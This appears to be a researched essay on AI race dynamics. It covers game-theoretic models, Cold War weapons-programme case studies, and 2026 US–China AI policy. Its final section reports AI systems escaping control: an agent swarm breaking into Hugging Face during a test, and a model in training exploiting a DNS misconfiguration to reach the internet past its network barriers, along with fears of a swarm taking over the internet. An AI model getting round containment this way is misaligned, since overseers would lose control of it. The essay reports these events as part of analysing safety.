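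The effect depends on a more powerful technology being available to move to. The 2013 model has no such option, so reducing the speed lost to safety could only help. If complete safety slowed development half as much, a lead of 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a related choice, in which the price of computing power affects how developers split their spending between safety and performance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research favours restraint because it lets firms advance further without any risk. But racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the technology possibly can.

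For these reasons, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* argues that technical safety research may not be enough without a strategy for deploying it. That seems right, but it is a weak argument against doing the research. A state that holds back only because a technology is dangerous will probably stop holding back eventually, and the danger then depends on how much safety research has been done.

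### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Commentators often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If they are right, reassuring a rival would not persuade it to hold back. Several recent papers argue that the description is wrong if a disaster would strike both sides.

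Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition. Two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk. A steady country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

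(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating if its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2. When the shared loss is above 2, neither country wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration also remains stable, so each country still needs to know what the other will do. This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt.

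If the race is modelled as a game with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and the race is unlikely to end soon. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the point more simply. Suppose building superintelligence causes a disaster with probability p, winning safely is worth W, and a disaster costs D. If the rival has paused, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is the better reply when

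p > W / (W + D)

If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a state is in no danger of losing to a rival that has paused.

This shows that a stable agreement is possible, but mistrust could still prevent one. The trust threshold from the earlier game also applies here. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, the race has only just stopped being a prisoner's dilemma when p is 11%. For pausing to be worthwhile at that point, a state must be 90% sure that its rival will pause too. When p is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure, but this rises to 71% if losing is 5 times as bad as winning is good. Fear of losing cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make restraint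 much harder to achieve.

A commenter also objected that leaders may value victory far more than the post supposes. Leaders have a personal reason to hurry if they expect superintelligence to extend their own lives, or if they hope to shape the whole future according to their own values. The commenter thought that real decision-makers rarely think about shaping the whole future, but the desire for a longer life seems harder to dismiss.

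In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the term *trust dilemma* and address people who favour an American race to superintelligence. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to great power war, loss of control or the decay of liberal democracy. Anyone who accepts these assumptions therefore has strong reasons to want an agreement.

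### When pausing serves a state's own interest

In the RAND model and in the LessWrong post, restraint achieves nothing against a rival that races anyway, because the risk to both sides stays the same. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that the risk depends on how carefully the winner has worked, as it does in the 2013 model. Pausing can then be worthwhile even alone, since the cautious state may still win and would do so safely. Their model has four main variables:

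- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1. Unlike in the 2013 model, a disaster can be much worse than losing.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overturn a lead.

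In this model, each state either races to develop the technology or pauses temporarily to make it safe. If a state that races wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states pause, there is no such risk, and one of them still wins in the end.

The paper's formulas give the value of C above which each state prefers to pause. In the table, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

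| Size of lead | Frontrunner pauses if laggard pauses | Frontrunner pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if frontrunner pauses | Laggard pauses even if frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When neither state has a lead, both race if the cost C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a stag hunt, in which both pausing or both racing is stable. Above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and the cost is 2, the leading state pauses even though it knows the other will race, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. Roussel and colleagues call this *subversion*.

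Restraint is easier when the prize, W, is smaller. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint that might not win is less attractive.

These are fairly modest requirements. When the two states are level, anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should pause unilaterally. But governments act on how bad they believe extinction would be, and the model treats both governments' beliefs as the same. If two level states disagree, the less worried one can decide the outcome for both. A government that thinks extinction is only as bad as winning is good will race. If its rival thinks extinction is five times as bad, the rival will then race too, because it would have needed a ratio of 8.9 to pause alone. Persuading one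 government of the danger may therefore achieve little until the other believes it too.

### What the models assume

All these models assume that safety measures slow development or reduce performance. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that haste could instead slow development if it caused small accidents that led to a public backlash. Stafford and colleagues note that the design that gives the greatest advantage may sometimes also reduce some of the shared risks. A government has limited use for an unreliable weapon, so some testing is part of development. The models apply best to precautions that mainly protect other people, such as containing a pathogen that already works as a weapon.

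*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a two-player race to artificial general intelligence, simplifies the process of learning by assuming that safety improves at the same rate for both sides and that neither can change this rate. The model therefore omits any decision to spend more on safety research, though a companion work examines that decision.

The models also treat each state as a single agent. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices and can always shift resources away from reducing risk. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party facing an election may prefer short-term policies that harm the country's long-term interests. Companies may want to race when their government does not, or the reverse, so determining which of them sets the pace requires evidence about actual AI developers.

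The most alarming results assume that the winner takes most of the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews reasons to doubt this. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erode any lead. Followers may also benefit from the leader's work without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a new fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner. But a government that believes the prize is decisive has the same reason to cut corners even if it is wrong.

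## What the Cold War shows about rivalry and unsafe weapons programmes

In models of a technology race, a government that fears its rival takes risks it would otherwise avoid. The United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly that position for four decades, and some of their weapons programmes went badly wrong. But secrecy, ambition and bad management can cause disasters even without a rival, so blaming rivalry requires evidence that it changed someone's decisions.

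### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons work, responded by reviewing its entire programme, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Time's *The Atom* says that on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, recommended an all-out effort on the "super", or hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, an ordinary atomic explosion would ignite a far larger one in heavy hydrogen.

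The commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the super. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and the same report asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield. The super troubled them because adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wished. The majority thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and worried about worldwide radioactivity from the explosion of even a few. They also warned that nobody could be sure a design worked without a full test.

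The committee had considered that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought American work on it would not deter a Soviet programme, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought it would not need inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test. Neither proposal relied on Soviet goodwill. In terms of the trust game, the committee was arguing that restraint needed little trust because the United States would lose little by holding back alone.

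York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that the bomb's advocates, however, expected no similar restraint from Moscow and thought that forgoing the weapon could reduce the United States to second-class status or force it to surrender. Recent events had strengthened their case. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and in 1949 communists won the civil war in China.

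President Harry Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb was clearly linked to fear of a rival. He met his three main advisers on the subject on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and replied that the United States had no choice. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) mentions only defence against "any possible aggressor". But Truman's order for a wider policy review, issued the same day and reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, refers to the "possible thermonuclear bomb capability" of the Soviet Union.

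That fear may have been justified. Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated an American halt as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. If he was right, Fermi and Rabi's pledge would probably have failed. The majority's argument would still hold, because the majority had assumed that the Soviets might go ahead. York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, thought in hindsight that the committee had been basically correct.

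In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Rivalry explains why the United States was testing such a bomb in 1954, but physicists in less of a hurry could have made the same error. The hydrogen bomb is therefore good evidence that mistrust can overcome restraint, but only weak evidence that it makes engineers careless.

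### The Nedelin disaster

Haste played a much clearer part in the Soviet missile accident of 24 October 1960. The Soviet Union was rushing towards the first launch of the R-16, an intercontinental missile meant as a response to the American Atlas, while many Americans believed there was a missile gap in Moscow's favour. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and eyewitness accounts.

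Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. The rules required everyone without an essential task to leave the pad first, but about 150 people stayed. They included Mikhail Yangel, the chief designer, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. The officers who should have cleared the pad were Nedelin's subordinates and did not feel able to enforce the rules in front of him.

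The fuelled missile began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers accepted. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes and let propellant into the fuel lines. This meant the missile could stay fuelled for at most two days, and nobody had a procedure for draining it. The head of the test range later claimed that his team had proposed draining it anyway and that the managers refused. In some accounts, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things.

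The next day, technicians ran several tests at once to save time. The Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice to ask when the missile would fly, and he sat in a chair within 20 metres of it. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a sequencing switch that was in the wrong position after earlier tests. The onboard batteries were already live, and as the switch turned it fired the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below. About 250 people were near the missile.

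An official list recorded 74 deaths on the pad, and 16 of the injured died later. Searchers also found two bodies outside the perimeter, bringing the total to 92. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150 deaths. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the truth until 1989.

Rivalry led the Soviet Union to build the R-16 missile, but the launch deadline had more to do with a ceremonial date. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket designer whose memoirs are the basis for Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), recalled that work was ahead of the schedule, which set the first launch for July 1961. Nedelin brought the date forward so the missile would fly by 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution. The investigators blamed overconfidence and a flaw in the control system. They also wanted the launch pad repaired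 within 15 days so testing could resume in November.

Rivalry probably made the accident deadlier by influencing the choice of fuel. The R-16's propellants are highly toxic and ignite when they touch each other, but unlike the liquid oxygen in earlier missiles, they can stay in the tanks for some time, so crews could keep a missile closer to launch. The United States made the same choice for its Titan II, one of which exploded in its Arkansas silo in 1980 and killed an airman. Launch crews can also die without a superpower race, as in 2003, when a Brazilian space rocket ignited on its pad during preparations and killed 21 people.

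### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work had stalled. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes this partly to the generals' preference for nuclear weapons and partly to Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics. According to one of the programme's scientists, the military command considered closing it down. Instead, sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to build a vast new programme around genetic engineering. In April 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons but has no means of verifying compliance.

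According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the work eventually involved five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Scientists tried to make anthrax and plague resistant to several antibiotics. A project called Hunter tried to combine bacteria with viruses, so that killing the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. According to slides by Milton Leitenberg for CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled was an older, unmodified type. But the modified agents had passed their tests and were ready by 1990.

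Of the Cold War cases, this programme comes closest to the pathogens that worry existential risk researchers. Some of its weapons used contagious diseases, including smallpox, and its scientists were deliberately making treatments ineffective, which would make an outbreak harder to stop.

The purpose of the weapons is less clear. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff thought the Soviet Union would come out of a full nuclear war worse off than the United States, and that an epidemic among American survivors could offset this. But the programme never produced a missile that could carry these agents to America. Many of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought the target was China, whose huge population alarmed Soviet planners after the border fighting of 1969. Leitenberg raises the possibility that the programme was a procurement effort "run amok", with enormous production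 capacity and no worked-out plan for using the weapons.

### Why the programme grew

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, did the most to win support for the expansion. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind and that the state would spend heavily on weapons. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Committee that new biological weapons were vital to national defence. Former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that weapons did not interest him much and that he wanted money and influence for his field.

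On this evidence, scientific ambition explains the proposal better than fear does. But the proposal succeeded because Ovchinnikov claimed that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make weapons, and he would have had a much weaker case without a powerful rival. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision. Three depended on rivalry: the scientists' lobbying, the military's habit of copying Western technology and the General Staff's view of the balance with America and China. The other three made the expansion easier: an existing programme to build on, a civilian industry that could conceal the work and a good chance of keeping it secret.

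In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Soviet officials seem to have been unimpressed. When the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that he had been given only a superficial look. The renunciation was also weaker evidence of American intentions than it might appear, because American officials considered the weapons of little military use.

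Former scientists remembered briefings in which the KGB told them, without ever giving evidence, that the United States was still making biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, and Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme had ended. Many of the people who built the weapons may therefore have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, while some of those who gave the orders may have found the belief convenient. Leitenberg also lists a simpler possibility, that Soviet leaders saw the end of the American programme as a chance to gain an advantage nobody else had. If so, the Soviet Union was acting like the hostile state in the trust game, and more reassurance from Washington would not have changed its decision.

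The expansion took place during détente, when tension was unusually low. Soviet leaders signed the convention a month before Brezhnev and Nixon concluded their first agreement on strategic arms. This timing fits mistrust and ambition better than high Cold War tension, to which 80,000 Hours attributes the programme. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that the Soviet Union needed Western credits and technology for a while and would continue its big military programmes in the meantime. A genetic weapons programme suited that policy because it used Western science and stayed secret. Someone who judged the danger by the state of diplomacy in 1972 would have badly underestimated it.

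Better relations in the late 1980s did not quickly end the work either. From 1986 the Politburo set timetables for destroying the stockpiles and filling lines, mainly because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors to Soviet sites. The military kept winning extensions, and advanced research went on. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers both knew of the concealment while Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to slow the nuclear arms race. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, finally admitted to the programme and ordered it to stop. By then the programme had powerful institutions of its own to protect it.

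### The American deception

American intelligence agencies may have helped to convince Soviet leaders that the United States was cheating. In the 1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents to pass false information about chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union, to mislead its weapons research. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, described in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) how Polyakov and other sources indicated to the Soviets that a secret American biological weapons programme continued after Nixon had renounced such weapons.

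The deception ended in mid-1971, after the FBI briefed State Department officials. Leitenberg says one of the officials saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council. Leitenberg doesn't know whether the Americans simply stopped sending messages or sent a final one to correct the record.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the American operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). They suggest only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, not that it talked the Soviet Union into the largest biological weapons programme in history. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials may have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans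 were doing so.

The dates are compatible with the false reports having had some influence. The reports after 1969 arrived just as Soviet leaders were deciding on the new programme, and Garthoff noted that the leaders intensified the work in January 1973. But he also found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme. The United States did have a biological programme in 1967, so the Soviet Union had a reason to expand its own that did not depend on false reports about cheating.

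There is also no direct evidence that the deception mattered. Leitenberg found no mention of it in any available Politburo document or in any account of the scientists' 1971 memorandum, and none of the former insiders had heard of it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the released documents date from the Gorbachev years, and Biopreparat's scientists did not have the clearance to know what informants had told the leadership in 1970. The deception probably made mistrust somewhat worse, but the archives that could show how much are still closed.

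### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. A military compound in the city mass-produced the bacterium for weapons. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected the compound was the source. Soviet health officials were still defending the meat explanation abroad in the late 1980s.

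After the Soviet Union fell, Matthew Meselson and colleagues went to the city to investigate and published their findings as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples that pointed to inhaled anthrax. The team interviewed survivors and victims' families to find out where each patient had been during the day in early April. Most patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the compound to the southern edge of the city. Further along that line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away.

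Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the compound had released a cloud of spores, perhaps weighing less than a gram. Of the 77 patients they identified, 66 had died. The Bangor Daily News reported at least 68 deaths.

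The team could not establish how the spores escaped. The best-known explanation comes from Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he writes that a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but the supervisor didn't copy it into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. He also writes that the plant ran around the clock in three shifts. Alibek was not there and learned the story later from colleagues.

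If Alibek is right, the immediate cause was a maintenance mistake that could also happen in a vaccine factory. Because of the rivalry, the Soviet Union put a large anthrax weapons plant in a populated city and perhaps ran it at a punishing pace. No known evidence shows that the American deception led to the deaths through the extra anthrax production, and the Soviet military had been staffing the site since 1949.

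Secrecy harmed people after the release because doctors had to treat an illness whose source the military would not reveal. The secrecy resulted partly from rivalry, since the truth would have exposed a treaty violation to the United States. But Soviet officials also hid accidents that broke no treaty, such as the one that killed Nedelin. After the release, the government closed the production plant but continued the programme, moving the plant's dangerous work to Kazakhstan.

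A smaller release involved smallpox, which spreads from person to person. During an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, the virus drifted to a research ship and infected a scientist, who carried it home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates this to 1972 and reports 11 further cases and five deaths, while other accounts date it to 1971 and report three deaths. Smallpox had an effective vaccine, and the outbreak stayed small, but a strain that could overcome the vaccine might have been much harder to contain.

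### Locks and safer bombs

American nuclear weapons became much safer during the Cold War. Their designers faced what Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) calls the always/never problem: a weapon should always explode when properly ordered to and never otherwise. Measures against accidental or unauthorised use can make a weapon slower or less reliable in war, a trade-off that in theory should lead rivals to neglect safety.

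In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation warned that the danger of an accidental or unauthorised explosion would grow as the armed forces held more weapons at higher readiness. They proposed coded locks, among other measures. Two years later, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, in one case with a lone young American soldier guarding them. Agnew learned that engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were working on a coded switch, and he helped persuade the committee to press for it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

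Many officers opposed the locks because a lock might jam or a code might fail to arrive, and a war with the Soviet Union might leave only minutes to respond. The Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said it had set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, but the Air Force denies this.

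Engineers also redesigned warheads so that if the conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash or fire, there would be almost no nuclear explosion. This design proved its value when B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium, but no nuclear explosion followed. Rivalry had created the danger, since the bombers were in the air as part of a force that the United States kept constantly airborne in case of a Soviet surprise attack. After the Thule crash, the Air Force stopped flying these missions with nuclear weapons on board.

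Luck also helped. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer who later studied one of them concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a full explosion.

Older weapons stayed in service long after engineers knew how to make them safer. In the 1970s Robert Peurifoy at Sandia campaigned for better protection against stray electrical signals, which might arm a bomb in a fire. New weapons began to include this protection in 1977, but the Pentagon was reluctant to pay for changes to older ones because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The weapons laboratories were worried about a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert, but the defence secretary did not order its removal from those bombers until 1990, as the Cold War was ending.

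These improvements show that a race does not have to drive safety down. They are also broadly consistent with the race models, which predict the most neglect where precautions mainly protect other people. An accidental explosion of an American bomb would probably have happened on American or allied soil, and during a crisis it might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The United States therefore had strong reasons of its own to prevent one. Locks also made it easier to keep weapons in Europe without handing control of them to its allies.

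The contrast with Sverdlovsk suggests that oversight matters too. Both countries faced the same rivalry, but in the United States members of Congress could visit a base, listen to a worried engineer and take the matter to the president. Leitenberg describes no equivalent in the Soviet biological programme. At Vector, its main virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive, and perhaps four people in the whole leadership knew everything. Reducing mistrust is therefore only one way to make such programmes safer. Stronger domestic oversight might also help, even while the rivalry continues.

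### Limits of the evidence

These four cases cannot show how often rivalry makes programmes unsafe, especially since most of them are famous because something went wrong. Hurried projects that avoided disaster get less attention, and a list of those would make haste look far safer. The US Navy, for example, brought its Polaris submarine missile into service years ahead of its original schedule without an accident like the one that killed Nedelin, and sent the first armed submarine on patrol three weeks after his death.

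There is also no suitable comparison for these cases, because without a rival the Soviet Union would have had little reason to start a biological weapons programme, and the United States little reason to start a hydrogen bomb project. Civilian accidents are a rough substitute. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. In 1986 operators at the Chernobyl power station lost control of a reactor with serious design flaws, some of which Soviet officials had kept secret from them. Neither accident came from a weapons race, which suggests that some of the carelessness at Sverdlovsk would have occurred without one, although we can't tell how much from two accidents.

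Historians can read what American scientists told their government in 1949, but the contemporary Soviet documents on the biological programme remain classified. Much of what outsiders know about the motives for it comes from scientists who were not present when their leaders made the decision, and who may prefer to remember their work as a response to an American threat.

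## Whether rivalry between the United States and China is making AI less safe

Outsiders have more evidence about AI than about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which leaders decided on in secret and for reasons historians still dispute. American and Chinese leaders talk about AI in public, and the companies that build it publish rules for handling dangerous systems. But the claim that rivalry is making AI less safe combines three others: that leaders cite the rival country when they reject limits, that developers neglect safety because of that country, and that catastrophe becomes more likely as a result. Each could be true without the next. For example, a president can blame China for a decision he would have made anyway, and a company can hurry because of a competitor in the same city.

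### How the two governments answered calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. An incident in July had also alarmed him, when a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him.

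President Donald Trump disagreed the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and did not want to share what the country knew: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

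In November Trump sounded more flexible. When an interviewer asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he replied, "I don't mind guardrails." He added that he did not want regulations to leave the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

Trump also said in that interview that China "has no guardrails", which is an exaggeration. In September the Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends safeguards, though these are not binding.

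Beijing was no keener on Amodei's proposal. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who blamed "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (People's Daily, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026), but he did not offer to slow Chinese development.

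Trump uses China as an argument against limits on AI, but he might oppose them anyway. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that in September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", a belief that would give him reason to reject a slowdown even without a rival. He had also long preferred to let technology companies police themselves. His softer remarks in November came after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and he offered to work with them on safeguards, so domestic politics may explain the change better than China's actions do.

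### Safety rules that depend on competitors

The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they will put in place before building or releasing a model that has them. Some of these frameworks make an exception for competition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's position is that "we may adjust our requirements", on four conditions:

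1. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision when it appeared. The provision does not mention China, and a careless release by an American company could trigger it just as easily as one by a Chinese company.

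Other companies have made similar exceptions. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it comprehensively rewrote its policy, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The new version added detailed safety goals and risk reports covering all of Anthropic's models, but dropped an earlier promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.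 This is fairly direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, although Kaplan was talking about competitors in general, not Chinese ones in particular.

OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so open use of its exception would leave a record. The changes it announced in 2026 were instead toward stronger safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on its legal obligations that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In September, it judged that its new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

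On 27 July the Beijing company Moonshot gave OpenAI a possible reason to relax its rules by publishing the full weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights can modify the model and remove its safeguards, and Moonshot cannot withdraw them. Within weeks OpenAI was tightening its rules instead. This is only a weak test of the exception, because OpenAI may not have considered Kimi K3 high-risk, and the break-in at Hugging Face that same month gave OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its rules.

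A company can also reduce safety work without invoking any exception. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The race models predict shorter reviews, but these don't show whether the company was worried about Google or about China.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

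The second pause began after a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get around OpenAI's network barriers and gain limited internet access on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases.

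These precautions put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A company that doubled its computing power every year would run about three months behind if monitoring made everything it did take 20% more computing power.

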